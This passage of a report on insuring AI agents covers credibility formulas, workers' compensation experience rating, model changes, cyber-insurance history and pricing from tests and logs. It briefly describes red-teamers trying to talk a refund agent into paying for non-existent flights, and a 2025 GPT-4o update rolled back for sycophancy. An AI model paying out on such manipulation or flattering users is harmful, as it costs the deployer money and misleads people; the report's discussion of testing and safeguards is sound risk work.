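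These two effects can be separated. Under the Gamma(2, 150) distribution, the agent's true rate has a 95 percent probability of being below 0.032, so information about the class lowers the upper limit from 0.06 to 0.032. The rest of the gap, from 0.032 to 0.0133, is the difference between a cautious limit and an average. The same distribution gives a 20 percent chance that the agent is worse than the class average, down from 41 percent before it began work.

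An insurer that covers many such agents should base the premium on the estimate, because agents that turn out better than 0.0133 will offset those that turn out worse. The limit is more useful to someone deciding whether one particular agent has proved reliable. That agent would need 150 clean units for the rule of three to bring the limit down to the class average, and even that record would be very little evidence about catastrophic losses that occur far less often than once in 150 units.

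*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that decision makers who treat the limit as an estimate may mix methods when they compare options. For example, a second agent with one claim in 50 units has an observed rate of 0.02. Comparing that with the clean agent's limit of 0.06 would make the agent with the better record look three times as risky. The paper also warns that combining several limits compounds their pessimism. If an insurer added the separate limits for ten agents with 50 clean units each, the combined limit would be 30 claims over their next 500 units. If the agents share the same true rate, their 500 clean units together give a limit of only three claims.

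One weakness of the estimate is that it depends heavily on the prior. The table keeps the class average at 0.02 and changes only how much agents differ.

| Prior | Standard deviation of true rates, as a share of the average | K | Z after 50 units | Estimate after no claims | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma(0.5, 25) | 141% | 25 | 0.67 | 0.0067 | 67% |
| Gamma(2, 100) | 71% | 100 | 0.33 | 0.0133 | 33% |
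| Gamma(20, 1,000) | 22% | 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.0190 | 5% |

An actuary can estimate K from the records of thousands of policyholders in an established line of insurance, but has to guess it for AI agents. Depending on the guess, a clean record could earn a discount of 5 percent or 67 percent.

### How workers' compensation discounts large claims

American workers' compensation insurers have used experience rating since the 1910s. In most states, the National Council on Compensation Insurance calculates each employer's modifier by a method set out in NCCI's *ABCs of Experience Rating*. The line at which the plan splits each claim, once $5,000, was $18,000 in most states in the 2021 edition of the guide. The part of a claim below this split point is the primary loss, and the part above it is the excess loss. The formula is:

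modifier = (actual primary + W × actual excess + (1 − W) × expected excess + B) ÷ (expected primary + expected excess + B)

W is the weight on the employer's own excess losses, and it increases with the employer's size. B, the ballast, is added to both the top and bottom of the fraction to keep the result close to 1. The table applies the formula to the guide's sample employer, for which W is 0.14.

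| | Actual | Expected |
|---|---|---|
| Primary losses | $68,584 | $56,172 |
| Own excess losses × 0.14 | $4,478 | $16,803 |
| Expected excess losses × 0.86 | $103,215 | $103,215 |
| Ballast | $47,400 | $47,400 |
| **Total** | **$223,677** | **$223,590** |

The modifier is 1.00, so the premium stays the same, even though the employer's actual losses of $100,569 were 43 percent below the expected $176,190. Its excess losses were far lower than expected, but they receive little weight. Its primary losses were 22 percent higher than expected, which was enough to cancel that benefit.

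This is Bühlmann's formula in another form, with expected losses in place of n and the ballast in place of K. The sample employer's primary losses get a credibility of 176,190 ÷ (176,190 + 47,400), or 0.79. Its excess losses get 14 percent of that, or 0.11.

NCCI also excludes the part of any claim above a state limit, which is $250,000 in the guide's illustration. The next table shows how much different claims would add to the sample employer's modifier under that limit.

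| Claims | Amount that counts | Added to modifier |
|---|---|---|
| One of $50,000 | $22,480 | 0.10 |
| Ten of $5,000 | $50,000 | 0.22 |
| One of $500,000 | $50,480 | 0.23 |
| One of $5 million | $50,480 | 0.23 |

Ten small injuries raise the premium about as much as one injury that costs a hundred times as much as all ten combined. Washington State, which runs its own plan, also limits how much a large claim counts. A $500,000 claim and a $2 million claim both count as $398,730 in a table published by the Washington State Legislature. North Carolina's rate bureau, NCRB, describes a further cap on the modifier itself.

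These discounts exist mainly because the cost of an accident depends heavily on chance. In NCCI's example of a fatal accident, benefits are likely to be much higher if the victim was in their twenties, with a spouse and three children, than if they were in their fifties with no dependents. The employer's safety practices may have been the same in both cases. An employer with ten small accidents, on the other hand, has had ten chances of a serious one and will probably have higher costs in future. The broker Gallagher likewise tells its clients that the frequency of claims predicts future losses better than their severity.

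There is good evidence from workers' compensation that past claims help predict later ones. When actuaries sorted employers into five groups by experience modifier, the groups with higher modifiers later had higher losses relative to the class rate. The rating plan became less accurate when its split point stayed at $5,000 for years while the average claim more than doubled, so even in a mature line of insurance the plan needs regular updates.

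More recent changes reduce the influence of large claims further. NCCI (2022) told the Texas regulator that it was revising both the split point and the limit on each claim. The Oregon insurer SAIF says in *How does NCCI plan to accomplish performance improvement?* that the new limit is the 95th percentile of claims in which a worker loses time from work, which is lower than the old limit in every state. It adds that very large claims are generally not expected to predict future losses. Split points now vary by state, with the aim of counting about 40 percent of expected losses as primary. In the Texas Department of Insurance's *Advisory Loss Costs* for July 2026, the primary share is between 33 and 53 percent for most types of work.

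The insurer still has to pay large claims in full, but the plan spreads most of their cost across the class through the class rate instead of charging it to the employer that had the accident. An insurer using the same formula for the refund agent would therefore need a class rate that already included the cost of rare, expensive failures. It could not work out that cost from the airline's own record of small refund errors.

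### What the formulas assume

All of these methods assume that the risks in a class are comparable. The Texas document lists expected losses per $100 of payroll for hundreds of types of work, and insurers have no equivalent list for AI agents. An error in the class average makes the price wrong for every policyholder with a short record. If the true average in the 50-unit example were 0.04 instead of 0.02, and K were still 100, the estimate for the clean agent would double to 0.0267. The actuary could not discover the error from that agent's record, because it contains no claims.

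The formulas also assume that claims occur independently. Suppose the refund agent's errors come in batches of ten because each faulty instruction affects ten customers before somebody corrects it. A batch of ten claims then contains no more information than a single claim. The variance of the claim count is ten times its mean, and the full-credibility standard rises from 1,082 claims to about 10,820. The airline's year of 12 expected claims would get a weight of 0.03 instead of 0.105. O'Reilly's *Case Summary* states that the rule of three also requires independent events, with a constant probability. Fifty million actions are weaker evidence of safety if most of them handled the same simple request.

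Complete reporting matters most when claims are few. If the agent with 50 clean units had caused one loss that nobody reported, the correct estimate would be 0.02, and the agent would not deserve its discount. Experience rating gives policyholders a reason to hide claims, since every reported claim can raise the next premium. Workers' compensation insurers have addressed this by giving minor claims less weight. In most states, NCCI counts only 30 percent of a claim that involves medical treatment but no lost wages, so a $20,000 claim counts as $6,000. This makes employers less likely to pay such bills themselves without reporting them. An insurer could similarly reduce the weight of refund errors that the airline reports promptly, although that wouldn't help with errors the airline never notices.

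Past claims can predict future ones only if conditions stay reasonably stable. NCCI generally calculates an employer's workers' compensation modifier from three years of data, leaving out the most recent year because insurers need time to value the claims. For an employer that renewed its policy in January 2021, the modifier reflected accidents from 2017 to 2019. A factory may well have had the same machines and much the same workforce throughout. If an insurer used the same schedule for an airline's refund agent in January 2027, the record would cover errors from 2023 to 2025, and the airline might have replaced the underlying model several times since then.

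## Whether an old record still counts after the agent changes

The airline's claims record can still be useful after its model changes, because experience rating compares the airline with its class. Last year its refund agent caused six claims when the class rate implied twelve. Suppose every airline moves to a model that halves errors, so the class average drops from four claims per million actions to two. Six claims is now too high a forecast for the airline, but the insurer can lower the class rate and still treat the airline as better than average. The record remains relevant as long as whatever made the airline differ from its class is still in place.

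The comparison fails when only this airline changes its agent, for example by connecting it to a new booking system. The class rate stays the same, but the six claims came from a version of the agent that the airline no longer uses.

### Changes that break the record

A change in volume is the easiest to handle because the insurer charges per action. An agent that processes twice as many refunds of the same kind should cause about twice as many claims. But growth can change the kind of work too. Trout and colleagues report, from anecdotal data, that AI use typically jumps when a company moves from a pilot to full production. The pilot may have handled only simple refunds while staff watched closely, in which case its claim rate is a poor guide to the production system's.

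Wider permissions can raise the cost of errors without making them more frequent. If the airline doubles the largest refund its agent may pay, the agent may make as many mistakes as before, but the most expensive ones will cost twice as much. Removing human approval can also increase the number of claims. If staff had been catching nine out of ten bad refunds before payment, the agent's six claims last year came from 60 errors, and without the staff the airline should expect about 60 claims a year. The insurer cannot see the caught errors in the claims record, because a refund that staff reject never becomes a claim.

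New tools and tasks allow an agent to make errors it could not make before. An agent that has only paid refunds has no loss history for rebookings, however many refunds it has handled. The insurer could keep using the old record for refunds and price the rebooking work from a separate class rate.

The effect of new instructions is harder to predict. A rewritten refund policy may make no difference, or it may lead the agent to overpay every customer on one route. Trout and colleagues note that two systems built on the same model can fail in radically different ways, depending on their instructions, safeguards and data sources.

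A change of model can affect every task at once, and the airline may not have chosen it. In 2025 OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model to be more agreeable, and reversed the update a week later because many users found it sycophantic. A refund agent built on GPT-4o might have become more willing to believe customers that week, even though the airline had changed nothing. Providers also retire old models, which forces the businesses using them to switch.

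| Change | Frequency of claims | Cost per claim | What the insurer can still use |
|---|---|---|---|
| More of the same work | About the same per action | About the same | The whole record |
| Wider permissions | Higher if staff stop checking | Often higher | The error rate, if logs include rejected actions |
| New instructions | Uncertain | Usually similar | Part of the record |
| New tools | New kinds of error | Uncertain | The record for work that doesn't use them |
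| New task | Different | Different | Very little |
| New model | Uncertain for every task | Usually similar | The airline's standing relative to similar users |

An insurer can sort claims this way only if the airline logs each change and its date. Each claim also needs a note of the model, instructions and permissions in use when the loss occurred.

### Whose record it is

The airline's claims partly reflect the provider's model and the developer's application, but insurers file each claim under the company that was legally responsible. Li writes that AI agents are not legal persons in any jurisdiction, so the law attributes their actions to their owners. Suppliers may be liable too. In July 2024 a California court let a discrimination case proceed against Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants. It held that both Workday and the employer using its software could be directly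 liable.

If the airline switches to another developer's agent, part of its record describes a product it no longer uses. The new developer may have no airline customers but plenty of claims experience from hotels.

Hierarchical credibility combines records from several levels. Jewell proposed it in 1975, noting that the classical formula left out data from other contracts in a portfolio that could be informative about the group as a whole. His method uses those data to improve the estimate for the group, and therefore for each member. The software package *actuaRE*, which does these calculations, groups companies into branches and branches into industries. Ohlsson used the approach to classify car models for a Swedish motor insurer. This closely parallels AI, because a newly launched car model has no claims history of its own, but its manufacturer's other models do.

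For the refund agent, the levels could be the class, the model, the application and the airline. At each level, the insurer blends the record with the estimate from the level above, using a weight from Bühlmann's formula. The table simplifies this and uses invented figures.

| Level | Claims per million actions | Weight on this record | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All refund agents | 4.0 | – | 4.0 |
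| Agents on the same model | 6.0 | 0.8 | 5.6 |
| Agents on that model from the same developer | 3.0 | 0.5 | 4.3 |
| The airline's agent | 2.0 | 0.3 | 3.6 |

The airline's own claim rate is half the class average, but its estimated rate is only 10 percent below that average, mainly because agents on the same model have a poor record.

The insurer can also write the estimate as the class average multiplied by one factor for each level, similar to Ohlsson's version. The factors are 1.40 for the model, 0.77 for the application and 0.84 for the airline's own practices. If the developer moves to a new model with no record, the insurer can replace the 1.40 with 1 and keep the other two factors. The new estimate is 4 × 0.77 × 0.84, or about 2.6 claims per million actions. This assumes that the application and the airline's practices work just as well with the new model, which may not be true if,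 for instance, the developer designed its filters to catch the old model's typical mistakes.

AI agents don't fit neatly into such a hierarchy. Trout and colleagues say that most application developers keep backup models from other providers, so one application may run on several models. The actuary would need a more flexible statistical model and logs showing which AI model handled each refund.

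There are also very few providers to compare. Three account for over 80 percent of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues. An actuary with access to the claims could measure each provider's average claim rate accurately, but could infer little from three averages about how far a fourth might differ.

### How actuaries discount old claims

Actuaries usually begin by restating old claims in current terms, for example by adjusting past costs for inflation. If the risk itself has changed, they can also give older experience less weight or amend their formulas. In a report on group life insurance, Milliman (2011) treats a permanent change in a group's risk as a separate problem that requires amended estimates.

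With K at 100 and no discounting, the agent's record of 50 exposure units without a claim cut its expected losses by 33 percent.

Now suppose the 50 units cover five releases of the agent, with 10 units under each, and the insurer halves the weight of all earlier experience at every new release. The current release counts in full, the previous one counts half, and so on:

effective exposure = 10 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16) = 19.4 units

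Z = 19.4 ÷ (19.4 + 100) = 0.16

The clean record now reduces the estimate of expected losses by 16 percent instead of 33. When a sixth release goes live, before it has done any work, the effective exposure drops to 9.7 units and the reduction shrinks to 9 percent.

A longer clean record hardly lowers the premium. The sum in brackets stays below 2 however many terms the insurer adds, so the effective exposure stays below 20 units and the credit stays below 20 ÷ 120, or about 17 percent. An agent with a hundred clean releases would pay almost the same premium as one with five.

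Discounting also raises the upper limit from the rule of three. With 19.4 effective units, the limit is 3 ÷ 19.4, or 0.155 claims per unit, compared with 0.06 for the full record. The discounted limit can never fall below 0.15, which is 7.5 times the class average of 0.02, so at that pace of change no clean record could show by itself that the agent is at least as safe as its class.

The size of the discount matters a great deal over the long run, as the next table shows for the same agent.

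| Weight kept at each release | Effective units after five releases | Credit after five releases | Highest possible credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10.0 | 9% | 9% |
| 50% | 19.4 | 16% | 17% |
| 80% | 33.6 | 25% | 33% |
| 90% | 41.0 | 29% | 50% |
| 100% | 50.0 | 33% | Approaches 100% |

Halving is only an assumption. With enough data, an actuary could choose the discount by checking how well agents' records before a release predicted their claims afterward.

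A fixed discount per release would also create bad incentives. An airline with a clean record would lose half of its effective exposure by installing a security fix, and an airline with a bad record could get most of that record discounted by releasing a few trivial updates. A better rule would base the discount on what changed, with no discount for a minor fix and a large one for a new model or task.

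### Will claims data always lag?

Trout and colleagues argue that actuarial models will always lag behind AI agents. Insurers usually enter a new market by offering limited cover and expanding it as loss data accumulates, and the researchers say this will not work for AI. Their main evidence is that the length of tasks agents can complete without human intervention is doubling roughly every four months. At that pace, it grows eightfold between annual renewals. They add that new uses, safeguards and vulnerabilities appear on a similar timescale. AIUC, which certifies agents, would benefit if insurers relied less on past claims and more on testing.

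The doubling time measures what agents can do, not how often they fail at a task they already perform. A refund is as long and complicated a task as it was last year. Growth in ability matters for insurance mainly because companies respond by giving agents longer tasks and wider permissions, and those changes do invalidate the old loss record. The pace of growth is also becoming harder to verify. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR calls its measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

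AIUC's incident and usage indices are more direct evidence of change, though weak. If incidents per unit of use really fell by 80 percent from 2023 to 2025, an insurer that relied on the 2023 rate would have predicted five times as many claims in 2025 as it received. It would have overcharged its customers and probably lost some of them. An actuary can allow for a steady trend like this one, but would find a sudden reversal much harder to anticipate.

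One reply to this argument is that rapid replacement also produces data faster. Trout and colleagues themselves estimate that the cycle of development, deployment and learning from use takes about 8 months for AI agents, compared with about 10 years for cars and 45 for airplanes. Use can also grow faster than the old record is discounted. If the agent in the example had doubled its work at each release, from 10 units to 160, its effective exposure would be 213 units. A clean record would earn a 68 percent credit, even with the weight of past experience halved at each release.

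But this works only for losses that are discovered quickly. An airline may discover a bad refund within weeks, while a customer's lawsuit can take years to settle. By then the airline may have replaced the agent several times, so its liability record will mostly describe systems it has already retired.

Another reason an old record may still count is that some causes of loss remain when the model changes. The airline still decides what the agent may do, who reviews its work and how quickly someone stops it when it goes wrong. The cost of a mistaken refund depends largely on ticket prices, whichever model made the mistake.

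Some indirect evidence suggests that such company-level differences matter. When researchers tried to extract copyrighted text from models of similar age and ability, the results varied widely between developers. Trout and colleagues attribute this largely to differences in safeguards. However, the experiment concerned model developers, and no published study appears to have tested whether a deployer with few claims while using one model also has few with the next.

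The report's detailed discussion makes the narrower claim that insurers cannot rely solely on past losses. The 17 percent ceiling supports this claim. A claims record can still justify a modest discount, but a large one requires other evidence when an agent changes often and its use isn't growing.

### The ransomware surge in cyber insurance

Cyber insurers have already dealt with a sudden change in risk. The average loss ratio of American cyber insurers rose from 37 percent in 2017 to 2019 to 67 percent in 2020, as ransomware attacks surged. In these attacks, criminals lock a company's files and demand payment to release them.

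The loss ratios through 2021 in the table below come from the *Report on the Cyber Insurance Market* (2022) by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which represents American state insurance regulators. The 2022 and 2023 figures are from the broker Aon, as reported in The Insurer's *US market premium drops in 2023 on declining written premium per policy*. The 2024 figure is calculated from a statement by the rating agency AM Best, in Reinsurance News, that the ratio rose by 4.3 points to 53.0 percent in 2025.

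The third column shows the gap between the average loss ratios of the five best and five worst of the 20 largest insurers. The gaps for 2019 and 2020 are from Trout and colleagues, and the later ones come from NAIC's company tables. The last column is total premiums divided by the number of policies, which is a crude average because many cyber policies are cheap additions to other insurance.

| Year | Loss ratio | Gap between best and worst | Premium per policy |
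|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 35% | – | $677 |
| 2019 | 45% | 53 points | $683 |
| 2020 | 67% | 74 points | $685 |
| 2021 | 66% | 85 points | $1,288 |
| 2022 | 45% | – | $1,856 |
| 2023 | 42% | 57 points | $1,659 |
| 2024 | 49% | 61 points | $1,621 |

The sources broadly agree. Weighted by premium, the company figures in NAIC's *Report on the Cyber Insurance Market* (2024) give a loss ratio of 43 percent for 2023, and those in its *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* (2025) give 51 percent for 2024.

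Premiums took about a year to respond. The average cost of a policy rose by only 0.38 percent in 2020, according to NAIC (2021), then by 88 percent in 2021 and 44 percent in 2022. The loss ratio stayed high in 2021 partly because insurers earn each premium gradually over the policy year. In 2021 they sold policies with $4.8 billion in premiums but earned only $3.6 billion. The ratio returned to its 2019 level in 2022, two years after the jump.

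Besides raising prices, insurers restricted ransomware cover, examined customers' security more closely and often cut policy limits to between $1 million and $3 million. The NAIC links the improvement in loss ratios to these stricter terms and to more careful selection of customers.

An insurer that looked only at the number of claims would have missed the surge in cyber losses. *US Cyber Insurers' Performance Improved in 2022 Amid Favorable Trends* reports Aon's finding that claims on stand-alone cyber policies became less frequent each year from 2020 to 2022. But the average claim grew by 66 percent in 2020 and another 25 percent in 2021. The workers' compensation formula, which gives most weight to the number of claims, would react slowly to a similar change in AI losses.

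Trout and colleagues see the gap between insurers as evidence that better underwriting and loss control reduce claims. They note that the gap widened sharply in 2020 and narrowed after premiums rose. In NAIC's data, it widened further in 2021 before narrowing.

However, ranking insurers by each year's results will always produce a gap, even if they differ only in luck. A better test is whether the same insurers keep doing well from year to year. Hartford did, with loss ratios of 16 percent in 2021, 11 percent in 2023 and 12 percent in 2024. But Berkshire Hathaway went from slightly below zero in 2021 to 86 percent in 2024, and Starr went from zero to 96 percent in a single year. Across the 18 insurers in NAIC's top 20 for both 2023 and 2024, the correlation between the two years' loss ratios is only about 0.1, or 0.4 without Starr. Skill probably explains some of the gap, but one good year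 is weak evidence that an insurer is skilled.

Premiums don't always follow losses. The cyber loss ratio rose in 2024 and 2025, yet insurers cut prices for the eighth consecutive quarter in early 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Insurance Market Sees Flat Premium* (2026). An insurer that raises its prices while competitors cut theirs may lose customers, even if its claims data justify the increase.

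Cyber insurers could afford to correct their prices slowly because, on average, claims cost them less than they earned in premiums, even in 2020 and 2021. If the risk from AI agents changed as suddenly and insurers took two years to correct their prices, they would be adjusting to claims from agents that their customers had since replaced.

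## Pricing from tests, activity logs and comparable risks

An airline that has just launched a refund agent has no claims for an insurer to study, and one that replaces its agent every few months may never collect enough. The insurer still has to quote a price. According to The Royal Gazette, Freddie Scarratt of the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re asked an industry panel whether insurers should use lawsuits to estimate the frequency and severity of losses or "plug into people's AI systems and stress-test them".

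Insurers have sold cover without much claims data before. Cyber insurance grew by relying on exposure estimates, scenarios and support from reinsurers long before it had an extensive loss history, as Zhu points out in *Insurance of Agentic AI* (2026).

### AIUC's pricing formula

Trout and colleagues combine the available evidence in a schematic formula:

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system specifications × sector × accumulation loading) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

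The expected loss is the severity multiplied by the probability and the exposure, as in any other line of insurance. The table applies this formula to the refund agent, using invented values. The accumulation loading is an extra charge for accumulation risk.

| Term | Main evidence | Value | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Comparable human errors, adversarial tests | $2,500 per claim | – |
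| Probability | Performance evaluations | 4 claims per million actions | $10,000 per million actions |
| Exposure | Usage data | 3 million actions | $30,000 |
| System specifications | Inspected safeguards | × 0.85 | $25,500 |
| Sector | Legal and financial stakes | × 1.20 | $30,600 |
| Accumulation loading | Scenarios | × 1.10 | $33,660 |
| Profit margin | Insurer's target of 10% | ÷ 0.90 | $37,400 |

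The formula has no separate term for claims handling, commissions or overhead, which a real insurer would have to add.

### What a mistake costs

The cost of a mistake is the easiest term to estimate from comparable risks. A wrongful $400 refund costs the airline $400 whether a clerk or an agent paid it, so the airline's records of staff errors can provide an average cost before the agent has made any. Trout and colleagues apply the same reasoning to copyright infringement, data breaches, bad financial advice and defamation, where a company's legal exposure is much the same whether an employee or a chatbot was at fault.

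Loss records for human workers are less helpful when an agent repeats an error. A clerk who misreads the refund policy may get a few dozen cases wrong before a colleague notices, while an agent could get thousands wrong overnight. Each wrong refund costs the same, so the agent's misreading costs far more in total. If the policy groups losses by cause, all the wrong refunds from one misreading count as a single claim.

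*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) collects 31 publicly reported losses, including the $812 that Air Canada's chatbot cost the airline and the projected $2.3 billion cost of a cyberattack on the payment processor Change Healthcare. The paper uses these figures as a rough check that the size of its assumed losses is plausible, not to estimate how often agents cause losses.

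When no comparable loss exists, an insurer can use structured expert judgment. Several specialists separately estimate a range for some quantity, such as the cost of a day's wrongful refunds. The analyst also asks them questions with known answers, and gives less weight to anyone whose ranges miss the correct answer too often. This keeps the most confident expert from dominating, but there are few known outcomes for AI agents from which to write such questions.

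For the largest losses, Trout and colleagues recommend red teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail. Testers might pose as customers and try to talk the refund agent into paying for flights that never existed. The results give an idea of how bad a failure could be, but they don't provide an average, so they cannot replace the $2,500 in the table. They are more useful for setting a policy limit or deciding how much capital to hold.

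Red teaming shows only the worst loss that the testers managed to cause. Trout and colleagues also write that it bounds the upper end of possible losses, but a more skilled attacker may cause a larger loss. A cap of $50,000 a day that is set in the payment system and that the agent cannot change is a firmer bound.

### From test failures to claims

The probability term is harder to estimate. Benchmarks test every model on the same questions, which helps an underwriter compare models, but Trout and colleagues consider them too blunt to price a particular deployment. They prefer performance evaluations, which measure how often one system fails under the conditions it will face in use. For the refund agent, a tester could write thousands of realistic requests, some with missing receipts or half-used tickets, and count the wrongful payments. Where several agents work together, testers can also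 feed one of them false data and see whether the others catch the error, a method called chaos testing.

A performance evaluation describes the current version of the agent, and the airline can repeat it whenever the model changes. It also shows differences that an industry average would hide, such as those between two agents with the same model but different safeguards. The insurer still has to estimate how often the failures found in testing would lead to claims.

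Suppose a tester runs the refund agent through 50,000 realistic requests and finds ten wrongful payments, or 200 per million actions. Most such errors would never become claims, because the customer returns the money, the airline doesn't notice or the loss is below the deductible. If the insurer believes that one wrongful payment in 100 becomes a claim, it would expect two claims per million actions, half the class average of four.

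The insurer can use this estimate as a prior and update it as claims come in. A count of ten errors has a standard deviation of about 32 percent from chance alone. The one-in-100 conversion is mostly a guess, so the insurer might assume a standard deviation of 63 percent for it. Together, these give the estimate a standard deviation of about 71 percent, which corresponds to a Gamma(2, 1) prior with exposure measured in millions of actions.

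In its first year the agent takes three million actions and causes 12 claims, twice the six that the test implied. Adding these claims and actions to the prior gives:

(2 + 12) ÷ (1 + 3) = 3.5 claims per million actions

Expected losses for the next year rise from $15,000 to $26,250. An insurer with more confidence in the test might have started from Gamma(20, 10), which has the same average but a standard deviation of only 22 percent of that average. Its revised estimate would be 32 ÷ 13, or about 2.5 claims per million actions. If the true rate is four claims per million, that insurer would undercharge the airline for years.

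More testing would improve the original estimate only slightly. Running 100 times as many test requests would almost eliminate the uncertainty from chance, but would reduce the standard deviation only from 71 to about 63 percent. The remaining uncertainty comes from converting test failures into claims, and the insurer can reduce it only with claims data.

### Usage data and safeguards

Trout and colleagues would estimate the exposure term by metering a company's AI use directly, as some car insurers do with devices that record driving. Model providers already hold much of this information. Their records could show how many requests the agent makes, which model version it uses, how often it takes high-impact actions such as payments, and whether people approve those actions as intended.

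A count of refund decisions would be a better meter for this agent than the volume of text, because a long conversation with an unhappy customer produces plenty of text and perhaps no payment. Metering should also make cover affordable for light users, who subsidize heavy ones under a flat price.

The system specifications term covers features that affect risk even if nobody can say exactly by how much. Zhu calls the degree of autonomy a first-order rating variable because it affects the frequency and severity of claims. Trout and colleagues would also ask who manages the airline's AI risk, and whether that person can explain basic safeguards such as the "rule of two". Under this rule, an agent should have at most two of three abilities: processing untrusted input, seeing private data, and communicating externally or making significant internal changes. The refund agent has all three, since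 it reads customers' messages, opens their bookings and moves money.

Better safeguards earn premium credits. Nuclear insurers have varied premiums by up to about 40 percent based on engineering reports, and cyber insurers offer discounts of up to 25 percent for excellent security. Trout and colleagues want larger credits for more robust safeguards. For example, a design that keeps a customer's text from ever controlling the payment system should earn a larger credit than a filter for suspicious messages, because an inventive attacker may get past the filter.

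The sector term reflects how much harm a mistake can do. A mistake by a bank's agent can lead to regulatory action and market losses, while the same mistake in a shop's inventory system may cost very little.

These terms overlap, which makes double counting easy. If the tester ran the refund agent with its filters switched on, the measured error rate already reflects them, and a 15 percent credit for the filters would count them twice. The sector term can also be double counted if the severity figure already comes from airlines. Multiplication also compounds errors. An underwriter who sets each of the six terms in the numerator 20 percent too high will charge about three times the correct premium.

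### Fire ratings and continuous monitoring

Property insurers have long used inspections to set prices. The Insurance Services Office, which also wrote the standard AI exclusions, scores American communities from 0 to 105.5 under its Fire Suppression Rating Schedule. The score depends on how well a community's emergency communications, fire department and water supply meet published standards. Insurers charge less for property in communities with better scores. A companion schedule uses more than 1,200 data points to grade communities on whether their building codes are current and how well they enforce them.

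This approach suits rare losses. Most houses never burn down, so an insurer learns little about the risk from a homeowner's clean record, but it can learn from inspecting the local water supply even if there has never been a fire.

Trout and colleagues imagine a similar score for AI agents, based on their guardrails, monitoring, stress-test results and governance. It is hard to decide how many points each safeguard deserves. They cite a finding that updated building codes save $11 for every $1 they cost, which is good evidence for the codes but doesn't show that a score predicts claims. The fire schedule descends from one introduced in 1915, so insurers have had more than a century of fires to check it against. The first schedule for AI agents would have to rely largely on expert opinion.

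AI agents also change much faster than water mains, so a score would soon be out of date. Trout and colleagues propose repeating the tests every quarter or so and auditing all of a company's controls every year. Auditors would give the airline time to fix any problems before a second round. If the problems remained, its premium could rise or the insurer could decline to renew the policy. Over time, continuous monitoring based on data from model providers and cloud companies would replace much of this work.

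The evidence from cyber insurance, where many insurers already scan their customers' systems continuously, is mixed. A survey of German businesses found that losses at insured companies rose by about 70 percent over four years, while losses across the economry rose by 250 percent. But insurers may have chosen customers who were already better protected, and Trout and colleagues acknowledge that scholars generally doubt that cyber insurers can improve security.

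### Pricing each task from its log

Xu and colleagues want insurers to price each task separately, based on the customer, the type of work and the log of the agent's actions. The same command may be harmless in a test database but ruinous in a bank's live database.

Their method scores every action in the log by rating how hard it is to reverse and multiplying that rating by a weighted sum of four other features: how much the action affects, how uncertain the agent was, when in the task it acted, and how clearly the log would link the action to a loss. Reading even a highly sensitive file scores zero because reading changes nothing.

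In the worked example, a coding agent repairs a program and then updates a company's live database. Eight of its ten actions only read or check something and score zero. The edit to the program scores 0.081 and the database update 0.621. The method blends the average score with the score of the riskiest actions and converts the result into a 22.1 percent chance of failure. With $29,200 at stake, the expected loss is $6,453, and the premium is $12,324 once it includes a charge for very bad outcomes. Few companies would pay that much to insure one database update, so the example is better read as an illustration of the method than as a realistic price.

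Xu and colleagues tested the method on 25,000 simulated tasks. A flat price for everyone who used the same product differed from the expected loss by $17,700 on average, compared with $569 for a price based on the customer, task and activity log. Under the flat price, low-risk customers overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per task, while financial customers received a subsidy of up to $55,000.

The error is small largely because of how the researchers built the simulation. For each task, they drew a hidden probability of failure, generated the agent's actions from it with some random noise, and multiplied it by an assumed average cost to get the "true" expected loss. The logs therefore already contained a noisy version of the probability that determined the true loss. The method's risk estimates from these logs had a rank correlation of 0.948 with the hidden probabilities.

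The subsidies result from the assumed costs. The next table uses the researchers' assumptions to compare the expected loss for each type of work with a flat price of $19,923, the average of the four losses.

| Type of work | Chance of a loss | Average loss | Expected loss | Effect of the flat price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial | 15% | $501,000 | $75,150 | Undercharged by $55,227 |
| Coding | 12% | $24,300 | $2,916 | Overcharged by $17,007 |
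| Web and support | 10% | $13,400 | $1,340 | Overcharged by $18,583 |
| Document | 7% | $4,100 | $287 | Overcharged by $19,636 |

This simple calculation reproduces the reported subsidies almost exactly without using logs. An insurer could remove most of the subsidies by asking customers what their agents do.

Real logs were much less informative. Xu and colleagues tested whether their method could tell failed coding tasks from successful ones in 5,000 logs. They measured this by the chance that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success, so guessing would score 0.5. Their model scored 0.637, and the combined risk score alone reached 0.548. A neural network trained on the agents' sequences of actions scored 0.676, so much of the difficulty may lie in the logs rather than the method. Even with a perfect score, the insurer would still have to work out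 which failures lead to claims, since most failed coding tasks presumably cause no insured loss.

The expert audit doesn't settle the matter either. It covered 300 real coding logs, not the simulated portfolio. An expert reviewed labels that had already been filled in and left 295 of them unchanged, but people are more likely to agree with a suggested answer than to reach it on their own. The expert fully endorsed the reasoning behind the loss in only 53.7 percent of cases and partly endorsed it in the rest. Xu and colleagues say that the audit supports the labels but not the dollar amounts, and that their results show which pricing methods work better, not what insurers should charge.

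Another limitation is that the experiment prices each task using that task's own log, which is closer to retrospective rating than to an ordinary premium. An insurer that sells annual cover needs to know whether this year's logs predict next year's losses.

Estimating expected losses accurately would also not be enough to keep an insurer solvent. In another simulation, premiums with a moderate charge for extreme losses covered the insurer's claims and costs in only 23.8 percent of runs. A heavier charge raised that share to 79.8 percent, but fewer customers bought cover.

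### Why the agent needs a defined role

Insurers can use an agent's logs to set a price only if the logs are comparable. Xu and colleagues argue that this requires the agent to have a defined role, meaning a fixed type of task, limited permissions and a history of similar work. The refund agent has a defined role if it can only read bookings and pay refunds up to a cap. A general office assistant that both books travel and rewrites contracts lacks such a role, because its past work may be very unlike its next task.

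They support this with a theorem about how many logged tasks an insurer needs before a price based on logs reliably beats a flat one. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the number grows in proportion to:

B⁴ × R⁴ × d ÷ Δ²

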